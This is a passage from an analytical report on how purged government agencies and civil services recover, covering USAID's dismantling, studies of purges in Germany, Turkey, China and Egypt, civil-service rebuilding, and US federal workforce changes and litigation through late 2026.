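The US Agency for International Development (USAID) had only one of the legal protections that Lewis studied, a basis in statute. President Kennedy created it in 1961, and a 1998 law recognised it as a separate agency. But the president could dismiss its administrator at will, and the White House reviewed its budget. In 1999 the government merged two other foreign-policy agencies, the US Information Agency and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, into the State Department but kept USAID, and another push to eliminate USAID failed in 2001.

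In January 2025 the second Trump administration froze foreign aid and began to dismantle USAID. By March it had cancelled more than 80% of the agency's programmes. On 1 July the State Department took over the remainder, although Congress had not repealed the 1998 law that established USAID as an independent agency. Nearly all the staff lost their jobs.

A single closure is consistent with a low hazard, but the way this one happened bears on Lewis's estimates. Statutes protected agencies between 1946 and 1997 because a president who wanted to abolish one had to persuade Congress. Lewis noted that since 1983, when the Supreme Court struck down the mechanism behind the president's reorganisation powers, any such plan has needed new legislation. In 2025 the administration emptied an agency without first changing the law. If later presidents can do the same, creation by statute protects agencies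 less than Lewis's figures imply, and a count of legal endings will miss agencies that lose their money and staff while their statutes stand.

As of December 2026, USAID is a censored case for the question of whether abolished agencies return. Less than a year and a half has passed since the transfer, and a revival would almost certainly need a change of government, but the administration that dismantled the agency is still in office.

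### Agencies that came back

Some agencies have returned. Britain's aid ministry, the closest parallel to USAID, has returned twice, after four years and after 18, both times following a change of governing party. A Labour government created it in 1964, and the Conservatives put it under the Foreign Office in 1970. Labour made it a separate ministry again in 1974, the Conservatives reversed that in 1979, and Labour restored it in 1997 as the Department for International Development. A Conservative government merged it with the Foreign Office again in 2020, and the Labour government that took office in 2024 left the merger in place.

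American agencies took longer to recover. The National Archives lost its independence in 1949, when it became part of the General Services Administration, and regained it in 1985. The body that runs Social Security lost its independence in 1939 and regained it in 1995. The Surface Transportation Board, successor to the Interstate Commerce Commission, became independent of the Department of Transportation in 2015, after twenty years. These cases can't give a base rate, because only agencies that recovered were included. They do show that agencies can recover after several decades. A study with a five-year deadline, like V-Dem's for countries, would miss nearly all of these cases.

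In each of these cases the work had never stopped. Archivists went on keeping records inside the General Services Administration, and British aid officials went on running programmes inside the Foreign Office, so restoring the agency mostly meant moving existing staff out of a larger organisation. The formal change can be small. Under Lewis's coding, the 1949 move of the archives counts as the birth of a new agency because the name and duties changed, while Social Security's independence doesn't because the name stayed the same. OTA was not absorbed into another agency, and its staff dispersed when it closed. USAID falls between the two, because the State Department kept some of its programmes but few of its staff. A future government could restore USAID's legal status quickly but would have to recruit most of its workforce again.

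## What mass dismissals do to an organisation's work

USAID lost nearly all its staff within months, but in most purges the government removes only some of the staff and the rest carry on. The organisation keeps its name, budget and legal duties, as INDEC did after 2007. The important questions are then how much worse its work gets and for how long.

A purge can harm an organisation's work in three ways. The organisation loses the skill of the people who leave. Those who stay may be afraid and put their own safety ahead of the job. The government may choose replacements for their loyalty instead of their ability. A later government would need a different remedy for each, but most studies of purges measure only one or two of these harms.

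### German science departments after 1933

In April 1933, about ten weeks after Hitler took office, the German government passed the Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service to remove Jewish officials and political opponents. The law also covered professors, because they were civil servants. Some university departments lost more than half of their scientists, while others lost none.

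Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, used this unevenness to estimate how much a department's output depends on its people. The study followed physics, chemistry and mathematics departments at German and Austrian universities from the 1920s to 1980 and measured output by their scientists' publications. Departments with many Jewish scientists were often among the best, so a simple comparison of output would mislead. Waldinger instead compared how much output changed in different departments. A second comparison used the Allied bombing of the Second World War, which destroyed many university buildings. The bombing was so inaccurate that chance largely determined which departments lost their laboratories.

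Losing 10% of its scientists cut a department's output by about 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, compared with about 0.05 for losing 10% of its buildings. A standard deviation measures how widely departments differ from one another. If their output followed a bell curve, a fall of 0.2 would move a department from the middle of the ranking to about the 42nd percentile, and a fall of 0.05 would move it to about the 48th. If the damage also grew in proportion to the loss, a department that lost half its scientists would drop to roughly the 16th percentile, though this is an extrapolation.

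The effects of the two kinds of loss differed even more in how long they lasted. According to Waldinger (2012), an earlier version of the paper, the bombed departments had recovered by 1961, but the departments that had lost scientists were still behind when the data end in 1980. Their recovery times are therefore censored, meaning the data don't show when, or whether, they recovered.

The missing work of the dismissed scientists cannot explain a gap in 1980, because a professor who was 40 in 1933 would by then have been 87. Waldinger attributes the gap to the departments hiring less able people afterwards. Losing star scientists did far more harm than other losses, because leading scientists attract other good ones. Once they had gone, strong candidates had less reason to come, and the weaker people who took the jobs were less able to attract good scientists in the next generation. By contrast,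 a university with enough money can replace a laboratory with one that is as good or better, because the quality of a new building doesn't depend on the quality of the old one.

The Nazi government also vetted new professors for their politics, which could have lowered the quality of hires. But it did so at every university, so vetting alone cannot explain why the departments with the most dismissals did worst. Waldinger's result is therefore mainly evidence about the effect of losing skilled staff.

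### How far a ministry resembles a physics department

Scientific output depends on a small number of exceptional people, and scientists choose where to work partly by who is already there. Most government work depends less on particular people. A tax office or benefits agency follows written procedures, recruits through examinations or standard pay scales, and does not rely on a few exceptional staff to attract applicants. A ministry should therefore lose less from each dismissal than a physics department does, and recover sooner.

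Some government bodies are more like universities. A statistics office, a central bank's research staff or a regulator of complicated technology needs specialists who could work elsewhere and whose reputation helps to recruit others. INDEC was one of these bodies, but after the change of government its figures recovered much faster than the German departments did. The comparison is rough, because Argentina's new government could bring back some of the people who had left, while few of the dismissed German scientists ever returned to their posts. INDEC's critics were also judging whether its figures were honest, which a new director can change much faster than the staff's ability.

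Studies of officials are more relevant to ministries, but they follow their subjects for a much shorter time than Waldinger did, so they are better evidence of the size of the damage than of how long it lasts.

### Teachers in Turkey

In July 2016 part of the Turkish military tried to overthrow the government and failed. President Erdoğan blamed the followers of the preacher Fethullah Gülen, his former allies, who had spent years placing members in the police, the courts and the schools. The government declared a state of emergency. Over the next two years it dismissed nearly 130,000 public employees by decree, including many who had nothing to do with Gülen, and printed their names in the official gazette.

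Bodrumlu (2024), in *The Role of Bureaucratic Purges in Shaping Public Service Provision*, converted 2,971 pages of dismissal lists into data and counted 129,093 dismissals. The largest decree, on 1 September 2016, removed more than 50,000 people in one night, including 28,162 who worked for the education ministry. The school year was due to start on 19 September.

A government could argue that the dismissals made room for better teachers, since many of those dismissed had got their jobs through political connections. Bodrumlu tested whether the dismissals made schools worse using difference-in-differences, a method that compares changes in places an event affected more with changes in places it affected less. If exam scores fell by five points in a heavily purged district and by three points in a district that lost no teachers, the estimated effect of the purge is a two-point fall. This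 assumes that scores in both districts would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

Bodrumlu measured the purge by the number of dismissals per 1,000 school-age children in each district. The outcome was the entry score of the district's most selective high school, which is the exam score of the last pupil it admitted. Where the dismissal rate was one standard deviation higher (1.45 more dismissals per 1,000 children), the entry score was 0.05 to 0.07 standard deviations lower. Bodrumlu reports this as a fall of 4.64 to 7.37 percent, but the scores are in standard deviations, so these figures are hundredths of a standard deviation. The drop was larger at middle-ranking schools (0.07 to 0.16) and similar at the lowest-ranking ones (0.07 to 0.09).

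These effects are small, but so was the purge relative to the workforce. The 30,513 people dismissed from the ministry by the end of the first semester were equal to about 3.5% of its teachers. The total number of teachers rose slightly, from about 863,000 in the year before the purge to 868,000 at the end of the following school year. If the purge harmed teaching, it did so by replacing experienced teachers with new ones or by leaving gaps in particular places. Teachers' unions of all political leanings complained of shortages. Eğitim-Bir-Sen, which supports the government, put the net shortage at 77,000 but the real one at about 120,000, because surplus teachers in some schools could not move to schools with vacancies.

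The weak point of the study is that other things changed in these districts besides the dismissals. The government also closed the private schools and exam preparation courses that Gülen's movement ran. Districts where the movement was strong probably lost private tuition as well as teachers, and the loss of tuition alone could have lowered the scores. The movement had also stolen exam questions for its members in earlier years. Where that stopped, scores would have fallen without any change in teaching, although Bodrumlu thinks theft was already less likely after 2013.

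Including the 2018 and 2019 exams makes the estimated damage larger, which Bodrumlu takes as a sign of a lasting effect. But in 2018 the ministry stopped using entry scores at most high schools, and the last two years add only 1,076 observations out of a possible 1,940 from all 970 districts. The effect may appear to grow because the set of districts in the data changed. The safest conclusion is that scores were lower in the first year and showed no sign of recovery three years after the first dismissals.

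Ordinary changes of government can do similar damage. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* studies mayoral elections in Brazil that were so close that the winner was nearly a matter of luck. It reports that a new party in office replaced more of the staff in municipal schools, and that test scores there were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower. These figures are not strictly comparable with the Turkish ones, because they are in standard deviations of pupils' test scores and the Turkish ones are in standard deviations of schools' entry scores. But the Brazilian result suggests that replacing many people at once disrupts schools even when nobody has reason to fear prison.

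### Police who were not missed

Bodrumlu found no measurable change in overall crime rates where the government had dismissed more police officers, despite expecting an increase. Property crime fell by 12.1% for each additional standard deviation of dismissals.

One possible reason is that the police had more officers than they needed. The staffing figures can't show whether this is true, because the government replaced the dismissed officers so quickly. The force shrank from 257,503 in 2015 to 250,738 in 2016, but a year later it had 260,226 members, more than before the coup attempt. Bodrumlu suggests that the police were also better prepared than the schools. The government had been moving or dismissing suspected Gülenists in the police since the end of 2013, and rival groups inside the force were ready to take over their work.

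Overstaffing is hard to judge from a national total. Turkey's schools had too many teachers in some places and too few in others at the same time. A ministry can likewise have more staff than it needs in the capital and none to spare in a remote province.

The measures are a more serious problem. Bodrumlu could match dismissals to provinces for only one decree, which removed 2,360 senior police chiefs and officers, about 14% of the 16,837 police officers dismissed. If the other 86% came from different provinces, the study misidentifies which provinces were heavily purged, which would tend to hide any real effect. Official crime figures also depend on police records, so reported crime may fall because a disrupted force records less of it. This could explain part of the puzzling fall in property crime. Chance could too, since testing several types of crime makes it more likely that one will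 show an effect. The result is therefore weak evidence that a police force can do without the people it loses, and somewhat better evidence that a government can limit the damage when it has replacements ready.

### Fear among those who stay

A purge can also cause bad measures. In June 1957 the Chinese Communist Party began the Anti-Rightist Campaign against people who had criticised its policies, many of them at Mao Zedong's invitation. By the end of 1958 it had branded nearly half a million people "rightists" and sent many of them to labour camps. In the counties with detailed records, about 60% of the victims were government officials. Mao then launched the Great Leap Forward, a drive for a sudden rise in farm and factory output, and a famine killed about 30 million people.

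He and Wu (2025) argue in *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* that the purge made the famine worse by frightening the officials who survived it. The state took a share of each county's grain surplus, calculated from the harvest the county reported. Criticising grain policy was one of the main grounds for being called a rightist, so officials had a strong reason to show enthusiasm, and they greatly exaggerated their harvests. To deliver the state's share, they then took grain that farmers had kept to eat. Between 1957 and 1959, the harvest fell by 13% while the amount of grain the state took rose by 40%, so officials appeared to be performing better by the state's measure, the amount of grain delivered.

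He and Wu gathered the number of purge victims in 1,389 counties from local histories. They compared how grain deliveries and death rates changed after 1957 in counties with many victims and counties with few. The two groups had followed similar trends before the purge. They counted a county as over-extracted if deliveries left less than 165 kg of grain per person per year, roughly the subsistence level. An increase from 55 victims to 226 (from the 25th percentile to the 75th) raised the chance of over-extraction by 11 percentage points and the death rate in a famine year from 26 to 28 per 1,000.

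Several checks support the argument. Two earlier campaigns of repression, both unrelated to grain policy, showed no link with famine deaths. The effect also held in counties where the party secretary had changed between the purge and the Leap, so zealous leaders who carried out both do not fully explain it. Officials in heavily purged counties were slightly more likely to have a record harvest reported in the party newspaper, the *People's Daily*, though this result is only weakly significant in some versions of the analysis.

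The Communists captured northern China before the south during the civil war, and the purge was harsher in the areas they captured late. In a further check, He and Wu compared counties close to the old military border and again found that counties with more purge victims had more deaths. But the estimated effect was nearly nine times as large as in the main comparison. Part of the gap may arise because this test covers only 1960, the worst year. The test also assumes that late capture affected famine deaths only through the purge. That assumption is strong because counties captured later also had newer local governments and more officials left over from the old regime, so the smaller estimate is safer.

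*The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, *Comparative Political Studies*, published online February 2026) argues that fear explains most of the effect, because the purge removed too few people for lost skill or new loyalists to matter much. Its victims made up less than 0.1% of an average county's population and were equivalent to less than 8% of its party membership. Officials often chose them arbitrarily to fill a quota, which made the purge a poor way of finding the disloyal. Purged counties did not replace their party secretaries more often than other counties, or bring in more secretaries from the north. These comparisons cover only the top post, however, and He and Wu say their data cannot separate the effect of fear from that of changes in personnel. The data also stop in 1961, so they cannot show how long the fear lasted.

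Fear can also make officials do less. Li and Manion (2023), in *The Decline of Factions*, studied how Chinese leaders appointed officials before and during the corruption crackdown of the 2010s. They argue that a broad purge makes officials avoid risk, because it increases uncertainty and makes the consequences of a political mistake worse. *The accountability dilemma in mass purges* (2026) describes inefficiency and economic decline as frequent results of anti-corruption campaigns in China and Vietnam. Both results are compatible with the famine study if officials do whatever seems safe. In 1958, officials who had seen colleagues lose their jobs for doubting the harvest targets exceeded those targets. During the corruption crackdown, any decision could draw attention, so it was safer to make fewer decisions. In Zu (2020), *Logic of Selective Repression*, the safe course was force. Across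 327 Chinese cities between 2011 and 2018, purges made local officials more likely to repress labour protests that were large or demanded social rights.

An agency can keep nearly all its staff, with the same qualifications and the same budget, and still do its work very differently. This kind of damage is the hardest to see from outside, and replacing the people who left would not repair it.

### Which officials a new regime keeps

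A government that selects only for loyalty should lose much of its competence, and it may not be able to govern well without it. The young officers who overthrew Egypt's King Faruq in July 1952 faced this problem. They wanted to break the old elite, redistribute land and build up industry, but they had almost no experience of government. The median age of their ruling council was 33, and only two of its members had graduated from university.

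Ketchley and Wenig (2023), in *Purging to Transform the Post-Colonial State*, used yearly editions of a directory of Egypt's elite to trace 674 ministers and senior officials from just before the 1952 coup until 1959. They measured how long each official stayed in post, which makes it possible to calculate hazard rates. They did not directly measure how well the Egyptian state worked afterwards.

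| Period after the coup | Officials still in post at the start | Left during the period | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 674 | 343 | 51% |
| Year 2 | 331 | 190 | 57% |
| Years 3 to 6 | 141 | 73 at most | 17% a year at most |

Officials who were still in office after the first year were no less likely to leave in the second. The risk dropped sharply only after two years, and more than 10% of the old elite were still in office six years after the coup. Some of those who left will have retired or died, but the main results hardly changed when Ketchley and Wenig allowed for age.

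The study scored each official for threat, based on factors such as seniority and royal honours, and for competence, based on university education and years of experience. Both mattered, but threat mattered more. A senior official with three royal honours, four government posts, no degree and one year of experience had a 4% chance of still being in office after three years. A junior official with no honours, one post, a degree and ten years of experience had a 40% chance. The officers purged the interior and war ministries most heavily, and were more lenient in foreign affairs, education and the economic ministries.

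When a government spares the people it would find hardest to replace, a purge should do less harm to an organisation's work than random dismissals of the same size. A study of such a purge will therefore underestimate the harm an indiscriminate one would do. The German law of 1933 took no account of ability, and some of the country's best scientists lost their posts, which may be one reason the damage to German science lasted so long.

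There is much less evidence about the replacements. Egypt's officers put their own colleagues into leading positions, but Ketchley and Wenig did not measure how well these appointees performed. In Turkey, the number of public employees on contracts rose from about 154,000 in March 2016 to 350,000 by the end of 2018, while the permanent staff shrank or stayed level. The education ministry hired many new teachers on contracts and began to select them by interview. Eğitim-Sen, a left-wing union that had lost many members in the purge, warned that interviews would let the ruling party choose its own supporters. Bodrumlu found lower exam scores after the purge but could not separate the effect of losing experienced teachers from the effect of how the ministry chose their successors.

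## How civil services are rebuilt

A government can rebuild a purged civil service by taking back the people who lost their jobs or by recruiting new ones under merit rules, which tie appointment to tested ability instead of party loyalty. Some governments did neither until foreign institutions pressed them. Past repairs have taken from a few years to several decades. In the United States, where more than 300,000 people left the federal government in 2025, some agencies began rehiring within months, under the same administration that had cut their staff.

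### Taking back the dismissed

After the Second World War, the Allied occupiers of Germany dismissed officials who had joined the Nazi Party. Many others lost their posts when their agencies disappeared or when they fled the lost eastern territories. Article 131 of West Germany's 1949 constitution required parliament to settle both groups' position. A law passed in May 1951 gave several hundred thousand of these people, including professional soldiers, a claim to a suitable post or a pension. Public employers had to spend at least a fifth of their salary budgets on people covered by the law. It excluded most former Gestapo staff and anyone denazification tribunals had placed in the two most serious categories, but the tribunals had put fewer than 1% of about 3.7 million cases in those categories.

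West Germany's law reinstating dismissed officials came six years after the dismissals, although many officials had already returned through local decisions. Their return gave the new state experienced administrators who knew the law and the procedures. East Germany instead dismissed most of its judges and replaced them with "people's judges", who at first trained for as little as six months. The ruling party used their selection to control the courts. West Germany's administration worked better, but the returning officials were only part of the reason, because its economy was also booming.

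West Germany was far more successful at restoring the people purged in 1945 than those purged in 1933, and accountability suffered. Historians commissioned by the justice ministry reported in 2016 that 77% of its senior officials in 1957 had belonged to the Nazi Party. In 1968 a technical change to the criminal code, drafted in that ministry, meant that the time limit for prosecuting many accessories to Nazi murders had already expired. Whether the drafters intended this is still disputed. Parliament passed a law in May 1951 to compensate officials whom the Nazis had dismissed, but few of the scientists who lost their posts after 1933 came back.

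In May 2003, the American-led occupation authority in Iraq, under Paul Bremer, barred the top four ranks of Saddam Hussein's Baath Party from public employment. It also removed ordinary full members from the top three layers of management in every ministry. Estimates of the number dismissed range from a few tens of thousands to about 100,000, including thousands of teachers. Bremer conceded in April 2004 that officials had carried out the policy badly, and let many teachers return. In January 2008, almost five years after the purge, parliament passed a law allowing more of those dismissed to return or draw pensions.

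That is slightly faster than West Germany, but the Iraqi law did not end the exclusions. In 2010 the body that enforced it barred about 500 candidates from a parliamentary election. German tribunals judged people individually, though often carelessly, while in Iraq a person's party rank decided the case unless a commission granted an exemption. Ahmed Chalabi, a politician with rivals of his own, led that commission. De-Baathification was only one reason Iraq's ministries worked badly. Looters had wrecked most of their buildings in April 2003, and an insurgency followed.

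### Recruiting under merit rules

The United States built its merit system to replace patronage, the practice of giving government jobs to the winning party's supporters. Congress passed the Pendleton Act in January 1883, weeks after Republicans lost heavily in congressional elections and had reason to fear that Democrats would soon control federal jobs. The act required examinations for some posts, let presidents add others by order, and created the Civil Service Commission, which counted the jobs covered. The shares below are rounded to the nearest five points.

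| Year | Share of federal civilian jobs under merit rules |
|---|---|
| 1884 | 10% |
| 1891 | 20% |
| 1901 | 45% |
| 1911 | 60% |
| 1921 | 80% |
| 1931 | 75% |
| 1941 | 70% |
| 1951 | 85% |

The share of US federal jobs covered by civil service rules rose unevenly and took almost four decades to reach 80%. Presidents often extended the rules shortly before they left office, which protected people they had appointed through patronage. President McKinley removed several thousand posts from the system in 1899. The share fell in the 1930s because Congress let many of Franklin Roosevelt's new agencies hire outside the rules.

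Merit hiring also came well before job security. The Pendleton Act stopped managers from firing staff who refused to give money or work to a party, but did not otherwise restrict firing. Goehring (2025), in *Bureaucratic Departures After Civil Service Rollbacks*, dates general protection to 1897, when McKinley ordered that managers could remove covered employees only for just cause and had to let them respond. The states were slower, as only nine had civil service laws by 1936, 18 had no system for their whole workforce until after 1960, and Texas has never passed one.

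These decades are a poor guide to how long a modern government would need to recover from a purge. The United States was creating examinations, pay grades and a commission for the first time, whereas a purged civil service usually still has all of them, at least on paper. The American record is more useful as a warning that presidents can narrow as well as expand a rule that rests on a presidential order.

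### Reform under outside pressure

In the 1990s the European Union told formerly communist countries seeking membership that they needed professional civil services. But it had no civil service law for them to copy and no penalty for backsliding after they joined. Eight of these countries joined in May 2004. Five years later, the political scientist Jan-Hinrik Meyer-Sahling examined their civil services for SIGMA, a joint programme of the EU and the OECD.

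Three of the eight countries (38%) had continued their reforms: Lithuania, Latvia and, less fully, Estonia. Poland, Slovakia and the Czech Republic had the weakest records, and Hungary and Slovenia were in between. With so few countries, judging Estonia more harshly would lower the share to 25%.

Poland and Slovakia both abolished their central civil service offices in 2006, two years after joining the EU. Poland restored a central head of the service through a new law in 2008, less than three years later. The Czech parliament passed a civil service act in 2002 but kept postponing its start, and most of it never took effect. It passed a replacement in 2014, after the European Commission had made EU funding depend on it. Hungary's reversal came in 2010, when Viktor Orbán's new government gave itself the power to dismiss officials without stating a reason. Outside pressure evidently worked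 while the EU could still withhold membership or money, and after that domestic politics decided the outcome.

### Departures and rehiring in the United States since 2025

According to official figures reported in *The Trump Administration and the US Federal Government Workforce, One Year in* (Baehler, 2026), 322,000 people left the federal government in 2025 after inauguration day and 102,000 joined, a net loss of about 10% of the 2.3 million civilian workers. The personnel office classified only 24,000 of the departures as involuntary. But between 150,000 and 200,000 people accepted an offer to resign in return for several months of paid leave, many of them under threat of layoffs or relocation. The purge was therefore larger than 24,000 but smaller than 322,000, since some of those who left would have retired or changed jobs in any year.

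The average staff loss of 10% is a poor guide to any particular agency's prospects, because losses varied widely. The Department of Homeland Security lost 1% and the Department of Defense 8%, while the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality lost 64% and the National Endowment for the Humanities 73%.

Some agencies soon wanted workers back, mostly for practical reasons. By November 2025, researchers at the Brookings Institution had collected news reports of more than 25,000 firings that agencies then tried to undo. The Department of Education spent $40 million keeping civil rights staff on paid leave, then recalled about 200 of them in December because complaints were piling up. After its services broke down, the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings, rehired around 285 of the 600 to 700 workers it had laid off, according to American University's *Safeguarding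 the US Federal Government Workforce*. The firing of staff who were handling a bird flu outbreak and staff who oversaw nuclear weapons alarmed members of both parties in Congress.

The best-documented case is the Institute of Education Sciences, which produces the government's education statistics and research. Of its 192 staff, 170 had left by January 2026. GAO's *Institute of Education Sciences*, an audit published on 1 December 2026, found that the Department of Education had decided in March 2025 that 20 people were enough to meet the institute's legal duties. Six months later the institute concluded that it lacked certain skills and started hiring. It hired at least nine people, including at least seven it had laid off, and advertised at least 12 more jobs. GAO concluded that the department had not understood the institute's needs when it made the cuts.

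The institute quickly rehired seven people, about 7% of the 106 it had laid off. Its statistics centre still had only 12 staff in January 2026, down from 104, and the institute had no plan for how many people it needed. The agencies that rehired did so because a service was visibly failing or because the law required the work, so functions whose absence takes years to notice are unlikely to be rebuilt.

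### Removing protection from policy posts

The administration has also changed the employment terms of some remaining staff. In October 2020, President Trump created Schedule F, a category for career employees in posts that influence policy. They would lose their protection against dismissal. The Office of Management and Budget proposed moving 415 of its 610 staff into it, and the Treasury proposed none. Joe Biden revoked the order in 2021, before any agency had moved a post. His administration later adopted a regulation to obstruct a second attempt.

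Trump revived the category on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, and renamed it Schedule Policy/Career. The personnel office still had to replace Biden's regulation, and published its final rule on 6 February 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026). On 3 June Trump moved about 8,000 employees into the category, far fewer than the 50,000 his administration projected. Roughly 97% of the posts were at or above GS-15, the top grade of the general pay scale, according to FEDagent's *Federal Workforce Shift Begins as 8,000 Positions Move into Schedule Policy/Career*. Biden's regulation probably accounts for much of the 16-month delay.

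The administration argues that voters elect a president to carry out a programme, and that career staff who obstruct it make the election meaningless. Scott Kupor, the director of the personnel office, told reporters that employees in policymaking roles must carry out lawful directives and cannot stay in those posts if they refuse (WTOP, *How the Schedule Policy/Career plan could reshape federal agencies*, 2026). He also said that the government could not use Schedule Policy/Career for mass layoffs. Under the rule, agencies still fill these posts through the usual competitive procedures, and staff do not have to support the president personally.

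Some research supports the concern about responsiveness. Kellogg Insight's *Civil Servants Often Work for Administrations They Disagree with Politically* (2021) describes a study by Spenkuch, Teso and Xu that matched federal personnel records to voter registrations. Between 1997 and 2019, about half of career staff were Democrats and between a quarter and a third were Republicans, and these shares barely changed when the president changed. The study also compared the same procurement officers under different presidents. Cost overruns were about 8% higher when the officer's party was out of power, so a $100 contract cost $113 instead of $112. Surveys suggested that officers of either party were less motivated when their party was out of power. This is a real but small drawback of protecting staff, and it is not evidence of sabotage.

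Critics answer that the order changes whom officials serve. Bednar (2025), in *The Return of Schedule F*, argues that a promise not to punish staff for their politics means little if they cannot appeal a dismissal. Baehler objects to the requirement to "faithfully implement administration policies", because career officials owe their duty to the laws that Congress passes. Bednar adds that when Congress exempted "policy-making" posts from protection in 1978, it meant posts held by political appointees who leave with the president. The personnel office correctly replies that the statute's text does not specify this. Another objection is that officials may develop less expertise. Much of what they learn is useful only in government, and Goehring summarises research suggesting that people hesitate to learn it if a change of president could cost them the job.

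The responsiveness argument is strongest for the senior posts that Trump moved, because their holders shape policy. It is much weaker for the clerical and computer staff whom the budget office tried to include in 2020. Trump can add posts at any time, so much depends on how many more he or a successor adds.

### The state of the litigation

By early December 2026, unions and former employees had won several cases about dismissals, but no court had restored protection to the 8,000. The plaintiffs in one of the main lawsuits filed in February 2025, waited for the final order and amended their complaint in June 2026, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Government Accountability Project v. United States Office of Personnel Management*. In August the government asked the court to dismiss the case, and both sides had finished their written arguments on that request by mid-November.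 The Treasury employees' union has a similar case under way. Another union dropped its own case to join a lawsuit in Maryland, according to Karira, Price and Martire's *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump* (2025).

Much of the dispute is about who may hear these cases. The government has argued in similar lawsuits that federal employees must first go to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an administrative body that hears their appeals. Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Civil Service Jolt Crafted With Eye on Legal Challenges* (2026) reported that the Treasury employees' union asked the Supreme Court in June to narrow the doctrine behind that argument. The union says Congress cannot have meant to send claims to bodies that lack the power to decide them.

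The administration has fired some career employees without following civil service law, arguing that Article II of the Constitution gives the president that power. In October, federal judge Jesse Furman ruled that such firings are unlawful and that the government's theory would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system" (Wagner (2026), in *‘Article II’ firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*). On 4 December, Wagner's *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge* (2026) reported that another court had let a similar case proceed. In September, a court provisionally blocked a "loyalty question" on federal job applications. Under a settlement, the administration withdrew the layoffs it had ordered during the 2025 government shutdown. AFSCME, a public employees' union that took part in the cases, reported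 both outcomes in *Unions Win Withdrawal of Shutdown Mass Firing Orders* (2026) and a blog post (2026).

Winning in court does not necessarily return fired staff to their jobs. In September 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that the personnel office had unlawfully directed agencies to fire thousands of recent hires, but he did not order the agencies to reinstate them (Bloomberg Government's *Trump HR Office Illegally Directed Worker Firings, Judge Rules* (2025)). The government has appealed and argued that the 25,000 workers are "simply out of luck", according to Law360's *25K Workers 'Out Of Luck': Feds Defend Layoffs At 9th Circ*. The Supreme Court also blocked several lower-court orders in 2025 that would have returned fired staff to work or stopped mass layoffs. The settlement over the shutdown layoffs helped the affected staff more because it withdrew the layoff orders.

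### What ordinary turnover and Florida suggest

Some turnover follows every change of president. Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis studied the records of 3.5 million federal employees from 1988 to 2011 in *Bureaucratic 'Churn' after Presidential Elections* (NBER, 2017). After a new president took office, the yearly departure rate of senior career executives rose by 1.6 percentage points, or 20%, which implies an increase from about 8% to 9.6%. About 100 more of them left each year. The rise was larger in agencies whose mission clashed with the president's politics. It lasted about three years, and turnover fell below its usual level when the president won a second term.

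In 2025, by comparison, departures equalled about 14% of the federal workforce, and several agencies lost more than half their staff. The earlier transitions are therefore a poor guide to how the hardest-hit agencies will recover. They are more useful for estimating how many of the 8,000 reclassified employees might have left anyway, because many of them hold the kind of senior post that people leave more often after an election.

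Goehring studied Florida to isolate the effect of losing job protection. In July 2001, under Governor Jeb Bush, the state made more than 16,000 managers, supervisors and confidential staff dismissible without appeal. Goehring used monthly records of 171,354 employees to compare those who lost protection with those who kept it. The two groups left at similar rates for more than a year, but by the second quarter of 2003 the estimated chance of leaving within the quarter was nearly 6% for unprotected staff and 3.5% for protected staff. Unprotected staff were no more likely to leave agencies with many registered Democrats, or agencies that had lost funded posts.

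The exception was the Department of Education, which was central to Bush's programme. In December 2002, a month before the governor gained formal control of it, about 5% of its unprotected staff left, compared with about 1% of its protected staff. The spike lasted one month. Goehring thinks dismissals during a reorganisation are a more likely explanation than voluntary exits, though the records do not include reasons for leaving.

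Florida's experience is evidence against the prediction that removing protection leads immediately to a purge, but it is weaker evidence about how employees behave. Staff who can be fired at any time may stay and stop giving unwelcome advice, which departure records would not show. Florida also had less conflict between the governor and state employees than there has been between the president and federal employees since 2025. However, Florida raised the unprotected share of its full-time staff from about 3% to 17%, while the federal order covers roughly 0.4% of civilian employees. Goehring's results suggest watching the few agencies a president cares about most, rather than the total.

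### What hiring can replace and what takes years

Staff numbers are the easiest thing to restore. The government hired 102,000 people in a year when it was trying to shrink, and its immigration enforcement agency grew by 29% by November 2025. A future government could refill posts that need general skills, such as call handling, accounting or routine office work, within a year or two if it had the money. Lawyers and computer specialists also train outside government, but they must want to work there. Applications for lawyers' posts at the Justice Department have fallen steeply, according to American University, which suggests that reputation could limit hiring more than the budget does.

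Other skills develop mainly on the job. American University lists nuclear security experts and food safety inspectors among the staff who will be hard to replace, and reports vacancy rates of 38% to 42% for meteorologists in some weather offices. Forecasters can study meteorology at university, but they have to learn how storms behave in their district by working there. A survey statistician needs years to learn why a long-running series changed its questions and how to keep the results comparable. The Institute of Education Sciences seems to have reached the same conclusion, since at least seven of its about nine new hires were people it had laid off.

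Rehiring former staff is therefore the quickest way to recover this kind of experience, but it gets harder every year. In Axios' *Where federal workers landed after Trump's purge*, former officials said they would return, although nobody is tracking where most of them went. Of the 170 people who left the institute, 54 retired, and few of those retirees are likely to be available in January 2029, when the next change of president is scheduled. The dismissal of up to 25,000 recent hires will have its largest effect later still. Replacing a new employee costs little today, but someone who joined in 2024 and stayed would have had ten years' experience by 2034, while someone a new government hires in 2029 will not have that much until 2039.

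## Whether broken norms and emergency powers are reversed

Civil servants rely on many unwritten norms, such as the expectation that a new president will keep a department's auditors. Hiring staff and restoring their legal protection does not bring these norms back. Broken norms leave few records, so evidence of their return comes from single cases. Emergency powers also free leaders from ordinary limits, but researchers can count them because governments declare, renew and end them on known dates.

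### A norm as a bargain

Rivals who keep a norm give up an advantage now because each expects the other to do the same later. Game theorists describe this as a repeated game, in which two parties decide every year whether to keep a norm. If both keep it, each gets a payoff R. If both break it, each gets a smaller payoff, P. A party that breaks it alone gets T, which is larger than R. The weight on the future, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 for how much next year's payoff is worth compared with this year's.

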